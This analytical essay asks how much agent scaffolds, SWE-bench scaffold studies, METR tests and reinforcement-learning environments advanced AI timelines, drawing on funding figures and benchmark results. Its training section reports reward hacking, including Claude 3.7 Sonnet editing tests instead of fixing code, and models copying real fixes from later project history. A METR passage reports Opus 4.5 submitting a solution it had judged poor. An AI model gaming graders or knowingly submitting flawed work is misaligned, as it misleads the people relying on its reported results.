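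Without Richards and Nakajima, somebody would probably have released a similar agent within weeks, but it might not have become as popular. The popularity of Auto-GPT and BabyAGI prompted the AgentGPT team to publish when it did, and a less exciting project released in May might not have attracted as much attention. If these agents changed timelines at all, they more likely did so by attracting attention than by contributing an idea, so their effect should show up in what laboratories built and what investors funded.

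### What followed in 2023

In June 2023 OpenAI introduced function calling. A developer describes functions to the model, such as one that takes a city and returns the weather, and the model replies in a fixed format with the name of a function and the values to pass to it. Earlier scaffolds had to pick commands out of ordinary prose and often failed when the model changed its phrasing. In November OpenAI added the Assistants API, which kept track of a conversation, searched a developer's documents and ran code. Hobbyists had been writing their own software to do these things.

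There is little evidence that the craze for building agents led OpenAI to release function calling or Assistants, though both came soon after it and made agents easier to build. When OpenAI announced function calling, it referred to what it had learned from plugins, which it had started before the craze. VIPS's *BabyAGI (Original 2023)*, a page on a teaching site, says the structure of Nakajima's code influenced early examples for Assistants, but it gives no source, and influence on examples doesn't show influence on the product itself. OpenAI almost certainly noticed that thousands of its customers were struggling to connect GPT-4 to tools. That may have led it to build function calling a month or two sooner, but it had its own reasons to build it anyway.

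The money is easier to follow.

| Company | Sum | Date | Connection with the wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adept | $415 million in total | by April 2023 | None: Adept announced its last large round in mid-March |
| Imbue | $200 million | September 2023 | Possible, but undocumented |
| Auto-GPT's own company | $12 million | October 2023 | Direct |
| OpenAI, from Microsoft | reportedly $10 billion | January 2023 | None: it came first |
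| Inflection | $1.3 billion | June 2023 | Unlikely: its product was a chatbot |
| Anthropic, from Amazon | up to $4 billion | September 2023 | Undocumented |
| Anthropic, from Google | up to $2 billion | October 2023 | Undocumented |

Adept's funding shows that investors were already paying for agents before Auto-GPT existed. It is less clear whether the wave explains Imbue's funding. Imbue raised its round five months after the excitement began, and some of the money went into training its own models to reason and act, which could advance the frontier. But it had been pursuing agents since 2022, under the name Generally Intelligent. Even if the wave was responsible for all of Imbue's round as well as Auto-GPT's, the total would be $212 million, or about 1.2% of the $17.3 billion that the other four deals in the table promised to companies building large models. Only Auto-GPT's $12 million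 can defensibly be attributed to the wave, and that is less than 0.1% of the $17.3 billion.

Some of the effect may have gone the other way. Kahn pointed out that free agents could threaten startups such as Adept that hoped to sell them. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital thought autonomous agents might be either a lasting change or a passing approach, and wrote mostly about the obstacles. Fees from users didn't amount to much either. Users paid OpenAI for every call, and Kahn warned that a program running in a loop could quickly run up a large bill. But if each of AgentGPT's early users had paid $10 in fees, OpenAI would have received only $2.8 million.

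### OpenClaw

In November 2025, when much better models were available, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger launched an open-source agent similar to Auto-GPT. It is now called OpenClaw and was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot. Users message it in a chat app, and it runs commands, browses the web, manages files and sends emails. Like Auto-GPT, it is a free scaffold that needs somebody else's model. METR's seven-month doubling time implies that by November 2025 the best models could handle tasks more than twenty times as long as in March 2023.

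OpenClaw had 180,000 stars within three months, according to Parameter's *OpenClaw developer picks OpenAI after rejecting Meta acquisition deal* (2026), and 247,000 by early March 2026. Auto-GPT has about 188,000 after more than three years. Enthusiasm was greatest in China. China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw's China frenzy* (2026) describes nearly 1,000 people, including a retired aviation engineer and a nine-year-old, queuing outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have the company's engineers install the program. Five Chinese cloud companies offered one-click setup, and Tencent's cloud service had 100,000 OpenClaw users. OpenClaw appealed partly because it can operate a program by looking at the screen and clicking, which suits firms with old software that other tools cannot connect to. This method is slow, taking three to five minutes for a report that a properly integrated agent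 could export in five seconds.

People also kept using OpenClaw. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, publishes how many tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) go through each application that agrees to be tracked. In March, OpenRouter's *App & Agent Rankings* (2026) listed OpenClaw first with 13.7 trillion tokens, ahead of the runner-up's 5 trillion. In May, OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* page, which gives usage over the last 30 days, showed about 7 trillion. Late in 2026 the figure was 10.5 trillion, but OpenClaw ranked only ninth. Since the number has fallen as well as risen, it can't be a running total, and the March and late-2026 figures probably cover about a month too.

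OpenRouter handled 22.7 trillion tokens in the last full week of March, according to *China LLM usage tops US for fourth week* (Li, 2026). At that rate, OpenClaw made up roughly 14% of the month's traffic. That is a large share for a program a few months old, but OpenRouter is a small part of the market. *Agents Just Passed Humans in Token Usage*, an xskill article that draws on an interview with OpenRouter's chief operating officer, puts the service at about 1% of the world's use of AI models. OpenClaw's traffic through OpenRouter would then be about 0.14% of the world total. Many users connect OpenClaw directly to a model company instead, and OpenRouter doesn't count that traffic. If nine-tenths of users do this, OpenClaw's share rises to about 1.4%, which is noticeable but not enough to drive the demand for chips.

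Li attributes the surge in OpenRouter's traffic that March to OpenClaw, but this seems overstated. Total use rose by about 2.3 trillion tokens in the week Li describes. If the March figure covers a month, OpenClaw averaged about 3.2 trillion tokens a week. It could have supplied most of the increase only by growing enormously that week, so other applications were probably growing too.

A few people can also account for a large number of tokens. Steinberger and two colleagues used 603 billion tokens in 30 days just to develop OpenClaw, by running about 100 copies of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* (2026). OpenAI paid for the tokens, which amounted to almost 9% of the number used by all of OpenClaw's tracked users on OpenRouter that May.

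OpenClaw's effect on timelines depends more on whose models process its tokens than on how many tokens it uses. Chinese companies made eight of the ten models that OpenClaw users relied on most through OpenRouter in late 2026, and those eight processed about 94% of the top ten's tokens. The one OpenAI model on the list processed 1.5%. These figures may overstate the imbalance, because people who pay for American models may be more likely to connect to them directly. Still, the demand visible on OpenRouter went mostly to cheap models from companies such as StepFun and DeepSeek, and it would have shortened timelines mainly by helping those companies catch up.

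OpenClaw appears to have helped at least one AI company, Moonshot AI in Beijing. China Innovation Watch reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 model earned more in 20 days than the company's entire revenue for 2025. It doesn't say how much of this came from OpenClaw, and a strong new model would have found other customers. It also says Chinese companies promoted OpenClaw partly to collect training data. If they do train on records of users' agents at work, OpenClaw could affect later models in ways that token counts wouldn't measure.

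Steinberger is the most direct link between an open-source agent and a leading laboratory. On 15 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it was hiring him and that OpenClaw would pass to a foundation with OpenAI's continued support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). He had turned down offers from OpenAI and Meta to buy the project. He was hired to lead OpenAI's work on personal agents, according to Outlook Business' *Peter Steinberger*, while OpenClaw stayed open to models from any company.

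It is hard to say how much sooner OpenAI will have a good personal agent because it hired Steinberger. The company already sold Codex and had agents that could operate a computer, so this work was well under way when he joined. Competitors were also close behind OpenClaw. Moonshot launched a version that runs in a browser on the day OpenAI announced the hire, several Chinese companies were building agents into their own devices, and Tom's Hardware credits OpenClaw with prompting Nvidia to develop a rival. Such quick imitation suggests that these companies could have built something similar without Steinberger's example, but that his example led some of them to do it that spring.

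## Coding agents on SWE-bench: how much the scaffold adds

Bug fixes are easier to grade than the open-ended tasks that people gave Auto-GPT. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez et al., 2023) contains 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each problem consists of a real issue, such as a bug report, and the project's code from before the issue was resolved. The model edits the code, and hidden tests determine whether the fix works.

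SWE-bench's problems and grading stay the same, so researchers can separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's by testing one model in several scaffolds, or several models in one scaffold. The results also show whether the scaffold's contribution lasted once better models arrived.

### The first working scaffolds

The 2023 SWE-bench results did not involve agents. A search program found the files that best matched each issue, and the model had to write a complete fix in a single reply, without running any code. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

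In March 2024 the startup Cognition reported that its agent Devin had solved about 14% of a sample of SWE-bench tasks. Devin was a closed product, so outsiders couldn't swap its model or its scaffold to see what each contributed. That spring a group at Princeton published an open scaffold that made the comparison possible. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models need software designed for them, much as programmers need a good code editor. The scaffold shows the model at most 100 lines of a file at a time and returns no more than 50 search results. It checks the syntax of each edit and discards invalid ones. To save space, it cuts all but the last five outputs down to a line each.

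On the full benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of the problems with the 2023 method and 12.47% with SWE-agent, nearly ten times as many. Claude 3 Opus went from 3.79% to 10.46%, less than three times as many. These multiples make the gains look bigger than they were because the starting scores were so low. Even with SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo failed on seven problems in eight.

Yang and colleagues also tested a halfway version on 300 of the problems. It ran GPT-4 Turbo in a loop but gave it only an ordinary command line.

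| Method | Problems solved | Average cost of a solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Search, then a single reply | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| Loop with an ordinary command line | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent | 18.00% | $1.67 |

The plain loop added eight of the 15 points gained, and the idea for it had been public since the ReAct paper of October 2022. SWE-agent's interface added the other seven, and its small details mattered. When the search tool showed matches one at a time, as many code editors do, GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.0% of tasks, down from 15.7% with no search tool. The model tended to step through every match, which could use up its budget.

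This was an overhang, because OpenAI had released this version of GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, about half a year before a small university group showed publicly how to make it fix one bug in eight. But the scaffold needed a strong model. Yang and colleagues also tried Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which did poorly as agents. Llama 3 could process only about 8,000 tokens at once, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The same scaffold would probably have achieved much less with the models of early 2023, so inventing it sooner would not have gained much time.

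### Changing one thing at a time

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, collected later results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that leaves out ambiguous issues and broken tests. With GPT-4o, scores ranged from 23.2% in SWE-agent to 38.8% in Agentless. Agentless takes the model through a fixed sequence of finding the fault, writing a repair and checking it, rather than letting the model choose its next step. GPT-4o apparently did better when ordinary software decided what to do next, which would make sense if its mistakes built up over a long series of choices.

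Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% in SWE-agent to 53.6% in a scaffold called PatchPilot. Part of this 20-point gap probably comes from differences between versions of the model. The lowest score is labeled as the June 2024 version, while the others that list a version are for the October 2024 update. Without the June result, the range is only 49.0% to 53.6%.

Upgrading the model inside one scaffold made a bigger difference. SWE-agent with additional tools scored 49.0% with the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with Claude Opus 4, released about seven months later. Mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of Python, went from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. Both gains are about 24 percentage points.

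With Opus 4.5, the 100-line mini-SWE-agent solved only four fewer of the 500 problems than OpenHands, a far richer scaffold that includes a web browser (76.8% versus 77.6%). Reducing Opus 4.5's reasoning from an extended to a medium setting made a larger difference, lowering mini-SWE-agent's score to 74.4%.

Three generations of Anthropic's models show how the value of a richer scaffold changed.

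| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Best richer open scaffold | Anthropic's own scaffold | Share of mini-SWE-agent's failures that Anthropic's scaffold removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 63.7% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 72.7% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 77.6% | 80.9% | 18% |

Anthropic's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from 11 points to four. Much of that is a ceiling effect, since a model that already solves 77% of the problems can't gain more than 23 points. As a share of the points still available (the last column), the lead fell only from 23% to 18%. For the best open scaffold, the same share fell from 22% to 3%, so outside developers had almost lost their advantage over a trivial loop. Anthropic's scores may partly reflect extra computing power, because a company can have the model make several attempts and submit the one that looks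 best. Guo and colleagues warn that the figures come from many sources with different settings, so they are not a controlled experiment.

Flawed problems could also hide how much a scaffold adds. The original benchmark contained broken tests, which can reject a correct fix, and any that remain among the 500 problems further reduce the highest possible score. If one problem in ten were impossible to pass, Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent would have had only 13 points left to gain, and Anthropic's four-point lead would be nearly a third of them. Memorised answers have a similar effect. The original fixes are public, and a model that remembers one needs little help from a scaffold. Yang and colleagues found no link between an issue's age and SWE-agent's success, which is evidence against memorisation in the models of early 2024 but doesn't cover later ones.

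These results inform Christiano's estimate of how much of the time gained by early agent work is lost later. A specially designed interface raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by seven points in 2024, but Opus 4.5 did about as well without one. Early agent work therefore made some capability available sooner, but later models would have reached the same level anyway. That suggests nearly a full day is lost later for each day gained, which is at the top of Christiano's range. This covers only the direct effect. Early scaffolds could still have brought AGI forward if they attracted money or supplied tasks for training.

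Scaffold work still helps, and some of it is mundane. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCreate*, noticed that agents on SWE-bench often committed their changes before submitting, which left the grader with an empty patch. Adding a check before submission raised the pass rate by over 2%. They also built an agent that reads the logs of failed runs and rewrites the scaffold to prevent similar failures. If that method works widely, a human developer's head start on a scaffold will matter even less, because others can have a model produce the same improvement.

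### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

Some readers of METR's time-horizon estimates suspected that its plain scaffolds understated models' abilities, because companies put far more work into their coding products than researchers put into a test scaffold. In February 2026, METR checked this by running Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex.

METR compared Claude Code with a simple ReAct loop, and Codex with Triframe. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Codex is a simple loop with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code is also a loop, but the model can hand searches and planning to extra copies of itself. Both products come with much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including advice to use to-do lists, and each company optimised its product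 for its own models.

METR used bootstrapping to check whether the differences in time horizon could be due to chance. It repeatedly drew random samples from the original results, allowing repeats, and recalculated both horizons each time. Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of samples, so neither had a clear advantage. Codex had a longer horizon than Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe but isn't statistically significant. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 did the reverse, so METR probably compared each product with the stronger of the two scaffolds for its model.

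METR allowed Opus 4.5 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 16 million. Claude Code's results had not clearly levelled off at 8 million, so the researcher repeated the measurement with 32 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed. Earlier tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not found major improvements from the companies' scaffolds either.

The comparison did not include the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI makes specifically for Codex. That version might do much better in Codex, though the researcher doubted it would more than double the horizon. A doubling would equal about seven months of progress on METR's long-run trend, so the test doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter. The software connecting the products to METR's tasks was also somewhat rough, and the researcher thought a few changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early,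 could improve their results moderately.

Claude Code and Codex are also designed for a programmer who checks in on the work, but METR ran them unattended. GPT-5 often finished by offering to do more, although there was no user to respond. In one run, Opus 4.5 did not identify its solution as poor until the last step of its plan, and submitted it anyway. The result is therefore good evidence about long unsupervised tasks but weak evidence about how much Claude Code helps a programmer who is working with it.

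### A study where scaffolds mattered more

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found larger differences that June. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that may require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. One scaffold was a simple ReAct loop. In another, the model first wrote a plan without using tools, and a fresh call then carried it out. The third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater.

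With Claude Opus 4.7, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 points on the harder questions. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this. On those questions, Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than Anthropic's smaller models did.

The 28-point gap excludes runs that Starace removed because a software fault had interrupted them. The fault affected many runs of Anthropic's models, mostly in the two structured scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures gives a gap of 14 points. If the fault struck more often on difficult questions, removing the runs favours the structured scaffolds. The simple loop also had a web browser where the others had a search tool, so some of the gap may be due to the tools. GPT-5.5 hardly depended on the scaffold, with a gap of six points on the harder questions and four on the easier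 ones. On the easier questions, the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did have the largest gap, at 23 points.

Starace's and METR's findings can both be right. Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money, so a scaffold that made the model write a plan added planning that a reasoning model such as GPT-5 would largely do by itself. METR also compared scaffolds that were already good, on work similar to what developers train their models to do, whereas Starace's simple loop used an untuned default prompt.

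The statistics leave room for agreement too. In METR's formula for time horizons, suppose an agent has a 50% chance on tasks of a certain length and a better scaffold raises this to 64%, a gain of 14 points. If $\beta$ is 0.7, as in the earlier example, the horizon grows by a factor of

$$2^{\ln(0.64/0.36)/0.7} \approx 1.8$$

A gain of 28 points would make it 3.5 times as long. GPT-5.5's six-point gain would lengthen it by only about a quarter, which a test like METR's could easily miss. The Opus results are harder to explain this way, since Claude Code and the simple loop performed almost equally well. For Opus, the difference in tasks and settings probably matters more.

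Other tests fit the idea that a scaffold helps most where the model lacks practice. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. Instructing the agent to stop and report difficulties, then having a script tell it to continue, raised the average score by 1.4 to 7.3 points. A scaffold written for the games scored higher still. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, the same instruction had small and mixed effects. The higher game scores also took more tokens, so the instruction may have helped partly by making the agent work longer.

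On the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench, Guo and colleagues looked at 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds and found that the typical gap between a model's best and worst result was 13.6 points. Opus 4.6, for example, scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in the Meta-Harness scaffold. Anyone can tune a scaffold for the leaderboard and submit a result, and the gap tends to widen as more people try. Even so, some scaffolds evidently still add a lot to a recent model on tasks that resemble programming. METR's result therefore suggests that the companies' products had no special advantage, but it doesn't prove that no scaffold could do better.

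### Scaffold gains as training compute

A gain of ten points on SWE-bench and ten on GAIA may represent quite different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new technique. The calculation starts with the score of a model trained with compute $C$. Adding the technique to a model trained with the same compute gives a higher score. The next step is to estimate $C'$, the compute that would produce a model able to reach that higher score unaided. The gain is

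$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they used published results in which a smaller model with the technique beat a larger one without it. For example, Toolformer's developers fine-tuned a fairly small model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, and it outscored GPT-3 on some tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so on those tests the fine-tuning was equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute. The fine-tuning itself took about 0.1% as much compute as the model's original training.

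For agents, the estimated gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than tenfold, based on a single agent that solved short programming exercises. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a factor of ten is worth about 20 months of growth. However, the agent cost about 80 times as much to run as a single answer, and the estimate covers only one kind of exercise, whereas a tenfold increase in training compute would improve a model at almost everything. Such estimates can also depend heavily on the test. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, a different technique, was worth a factor of more than 3,900 on following instructions and nothing on many other benchmarks.

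SWE-agent's gain is hard to put in these units because doing so requires estimating how large a model would have to be to score 12.47% in a single reply, when the best published score without a loop was 3.8%. Davidson and colleagues also left open how the gains would change as models grew. Some techniques, such as chain of thought, worked better in larger models. The results on SWE-bench Verified suggest that elaborate open scaffolds helped less as models grew, so a forecast that added a fixed tenfold gain to every new model would overstate what scaffolds contribute.

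### How much capability remains unused

If existing models have much unused capability, agent builders could still cause a sudden jump. The 2025 forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that they could, because people discovered most of what GPT-3 could do only after its release, and companies now move on to the next model before they understand the current one. The author, who had studied open-source models at the AI company Conjecture, thought better prompts, scaffolds, fine-tuning and sampling would get more out of existing models. On this view, a safety rule that applies once a model shows a dangerous ability may take effect too late, because the model had the ability before anyone found it.

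Several commenters disagreed. One believed that the overhang had stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now draws out most of the easily available capability. They thought that spending vastly more on running a model might preview what would be normal in six to 12 months, but at a somewhat impractical cost. Another said that current models mostly failed because they weren't intelligent enough, and asked the author to name a task that better scaffolding would let them do. The author replied that being unable to name one proved little, since people in 2025 knew far more about using models than they had three years earlier.

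Another commenter suggested testing whether the best models of six, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's if people got everything possible out of them. Results on SWE-bench Verified partly answer this. Starace cites a 2025 forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with little effort to draw out its abilities and 62.2% with a lot. The extra effort was worth roughly one release, since the higher score nearly matches the 63.7% that Anthropic reported for its next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it is well below the 73.2% that Opus 4 scored soon afterwards.

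Much of the argument was about an experiment in which METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering difficult questions. In a basic scaffold, the raw model succeeded on about 5% of them. The version that OpenAI had further trained and released in June 2023 succeeded on about 30%, a gain that METR put at 26 points. METR then added tools, improved the prompts, and had the model propose eight actions at every step so that a second model, trained on nearly 9,000 human ratings, could choose the best. These changes raised the score by another eight points, which wasn't statistically significant. With the same model, Auto-GPT did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold.

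One commenter concluded that METR had gained less from its own work than it would have from waiting six months for AI companies to improve their post-training. The commenter also doubted that even the best scaffold from three years later would have changed the results drastically. The post's author objected that METR was not in the business of building coding agents, and that products such as Claude Code exist because scaffolds matter. METR later found that Claude Code did no better than a simple loop on METR's tasks, which weakens this objection.

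METR may have overstated what OpenAI's training added, because it spent only a day or two trying to get better results from the raw model. It also tried a limited set of techniques and expected that substantial improvement was still possible. But the eight points it measured are close to the seven that SWE-agent's interface added to a plain loop, and the similar results from two independent teams make it more likely that good scaffolds added about this much to GPT-4.

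Models may have more untapped ability in skills that developers have worked on less. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 438*, described an overhang in cyber capabilities, with models showing more skill as people got better at eliciting it. The commenters' doubts apply best to ordinary coding, where companies had already spent the most effort.

The 26 points also partly support the post's author, because OpenAI got them from a model it had already built. Further training drew out a large amount of capability that prompts and tools had left unused in the raw GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues found that such training typically cost less than 1% as much as building the model, but outsiders couldn't do it properly without full access to GPT-4. The commenter who dismissed better scaffolds accepted this part of the argument. Reasoning models had shown that more training could draw out a good deal of unused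 capability, though the commenter did not know how much was left.

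## Training models on agent tasks

OpenAI relied heavily on human ratings of the model's answers to turn the raw GPT-4 into a product. Since 2024, AI companies have also trained models by checking whether they complete a task. The tasks and graders that agent researchers use to test one agent can therefore help train the next frontier model directly. Gains from training also tend to last longer than gains from a better prompt. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) describes improving the model as slower but more stable, and improving the scaffold as faster and easier to reverse.

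### From a bug report to a change in the weights

The earlier calendar program, which adds a month to 31 January and gets 31 February, can become a training task. An engineer packs the faulty program into a container, a self-contained software setup that a company can start thousands of times. The bug report becomes the model's prompt. The environment determines what the model may do, in this case run commands and edit files. The engineer also supplies a grader, which runs the tests that failed because of the bug, along with tests that already passed and should still pass. Without the second set, a model could fix the date, break the rest of the calendar and still get full marks.

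Training on the task then goes as follows.

1. The company starts, say, 64 copies of the container, and the model attempts the repair in each. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. In each copy, the model reads files, runs commands and makes edits until it declares the job finished.
3. The grader runs the tests and scores the attempt 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fail.
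4. The training software compares each score with the average of the 64. It then adjusts the model's weights so that the actions in better attempts become more likely and those in worse attempts less likely.
5. The company repeats the process with thousands of other tasks.

Patel and Kourabi (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common version of this method called GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. At its core, each attempt counts for or against the actions it contains by the amount

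$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's score and $\bar{r}$ is the average. If 16 of the 64 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 64 succeed, the average is 1 and every attempt counts zero. The same happens if all 64 fail. (GRPO also rescales these amounts, but rescaling zero still gives zero.) The company has then paid for 64 attempts and the model has learned nothing.

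Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI companies for an Epoch AI newsletter, heard that buyers want tasks that the model passes at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. At 2%, this is about 73% for 64 attempts and 92% for 128. A task that the model never passes may be impossible, so one founder wanted proof that a person had solved it without seeing the answer.

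The right task difficulty changes as the model improves. With training, the model begins to succeed at some tasks it always failed before, and a company may drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Environments stay useful longer than individual tasks, since one copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks and be reused for later models.

A model can also earn reward by tricking the grader, which researchers call reward hacking. Patel and Kourabi describe an outside evaluation in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited the tests instead of fixing the code. A model can also look through the project's later history and copy the real fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to such tricks as the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become less prone to cheating over the previous year.

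### o1 and what followed

This kind of training predates its use on agents. OpenAI made o1, first released in September 2024, by applying reinforcement learning to GPT-4o with mathematics and coding problems that had checkable answers. The model reasoned at length before answering, without needing a scaffold for browsing the web or repairing programs. Its biggest gains were in subjects where a computer could check the answer.

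DeepSeek's R1 paper followed in January 2025 and showed publicly that reinforcement learning could produce reasoning similar to o1's. Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, calls this a "really big deal". DeepSeek already knew from o1 that such a model was possible, so R1 isn't an independent invention. But DeepSeek published a comparable method four months after o1, so it was probably not years away from finding one alone. Very little of o1's effect on timelines, whatever its size, is due to people who built agents.

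Agent work became more relevant with the next models, which learned to use tools as they reasoned. Patel and Kourabi give the example of o3 answering a question about the population density of Zürich. The model searches for the population and then the area, runs a line of code to divide one by the other, and answers. Training this behaviour requires problems that are too hard to solve without tools, since a model that can solve them unaided may never learn to use tools. Companies then moved on to training models on whole jobs, such as repairing software, finding the cheapest flat on a copy of a rental website, or building a summary table in a spreadsheet.

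By December 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was calling reinforcement learning with checkable rewards the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months the company's progress came entirely from training done after that base was complete. Even if this is right, we can't tell how much of the progress came from agent tasks, because the same training included mathematics, short coding problems and work on the model's manner.

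These gains were also cheap at first. In June 2025 Patel and Kourabi wrote that laboratories spent little on reinforcement learning compared with pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Google probably used less than 5% as much computing power on the later training stages of Gemini 2.5 Pro as on its pre-training. Companies could therefore spend much more, provided they found enough good tasks.

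### What agent research supplied

The clearest contribution of language-agent research to training is the format of coding tasks. Barber and Denain describe training environments with the same parts as a SWE-bench problem, and some of their interviewees use SWE-bench Verified's labels for the two kinds of test. But programmers had been writing tests alongside their fixes for decades, GitHub held hundreds of thousands of examples, and OpenAI was already training o1 on code it could check. A lab that wanted a model to fix software would have arrived at this format quickly anyway. SWE-bench's format may have saved a few months, but the benchmark probably had more effect by giving companies a score to compete over.

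Outsiders contributed even less to tool-calling conventions. The basic loop goes back to ReAct, but OpenAI designed its own function calling. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to other software. Environment builders now use it to turn ordinary programs into places to train models. HUD, for example, sells tools that put a browser or spreadsheet in a container and translate the model's calls into clicks and typing.

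Open datasets show how to produce tasks in bulk. SWE-rebench starts with about 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 GitHub projects. Its software keeps changes that resolved a well-described problem and came with tests. A language model then works out how to install each project, and the software runs the tests before and after the fix. That leaves 21,336 tasks, fewer than one in 20 of the original changes. SWE-smith, which some of SWE-bench's creators helped make, avoids this waste by planting new bugs in working code. A model writes subtle errors or undoes an old fix, or a simple program deletes a loop or swaps two branches. SWE-smith keeps any bug that breaks at least one existing test. SWE-Gym is another public collection for training software agents.

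Kourabi and Patel infer that laboratories probably combine both approaches. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, so it had its own pipeline or had adapted someone else's. The large laboratories also have private code, and Kourabi and Patel believe that companies have bought failed startups just to turn the startups' code into environments. Open datasets have probably helped universities and smaller companies, which would have struggled to build such pipelines, more than they have helped frontier laboratories.

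Data from products is harder to replace, because engineering skill can't produce it without users. Cursor and Windsurf, two companies that sell coding tools, see what programmers ask for, and Kourabi and Patel credit this data with letting the companies train competitive models without a large laboratory's resources. But laboratories can collect such data by launching their own products, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did, so the main effect of Cursor's data was to add another company capable of training good models. Data from a popular agent still improves its successor, especially when a laboratory sells the agent.

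The evidence on staff is mostly anecdotal. Jimenez and Yang, two of SWE-bench's creators, co-wrote OpenAI's 2024 announcement of SWE-bench Verified, which shows that they collaborated closely with the company. Some staff of Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, joined Meta's Superintelligence group, a few of them to work on safety and evaluations. The field gains little when one laboratory hires someone another would have hired. But skilled people do seem scarce. One researcher told Barber and Denain that the best people for the job are probably those who create benchmarks that others use. If so, moving such people from universities into laboratories may have sped up training more than publishing their datasets did.

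### What the tasks cost

The interviews and press reports give a rough price list.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| One task | usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Computing power to train on one task | about $2,400 |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Typical supplier's contract, per quarter | six or seven figures |
| Anthropic's spending on environments over a year, as reportedly discussed in September 2025 | over $1 billion |
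| OpenAI's computing power for research and development, projected for 2026 | about $19 billion |

The estimate of $2,400 in computing power per task comes from Mechanize, which sells tasks, and a high figure makes expensive tasks look like good value. If the estimate is about right, computing power makes up more than half the total cost of a $2,000 task and over 90% of the total for a $200 task. A bad task would then waste far more than its purchase price. If one task in five is broken, about a fifth of the computing power is wasted.

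At these prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and five million tasks, and training on them would cost another $1.2 billion to $12 billion. OpenAI's entire research budget for computing power is about $19 billion, and Anthropic is smaller, so Anthropic could hardly use five million cheap tasks. The money would more plausibly go to expensive tasks, detailed copies of software and exclusive rights, which raise the price four- or fivefold.

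Environments are thus a small part of the cost of developing a frontier model. They could still limit how fast models improve, because extra computing power does little without suitable tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts to write tasks was fairly easy, but that managing them and checking their work was hard, including making sure that they weren't having a language model do it. One founder said that only this difficulty kept the company from selling more.

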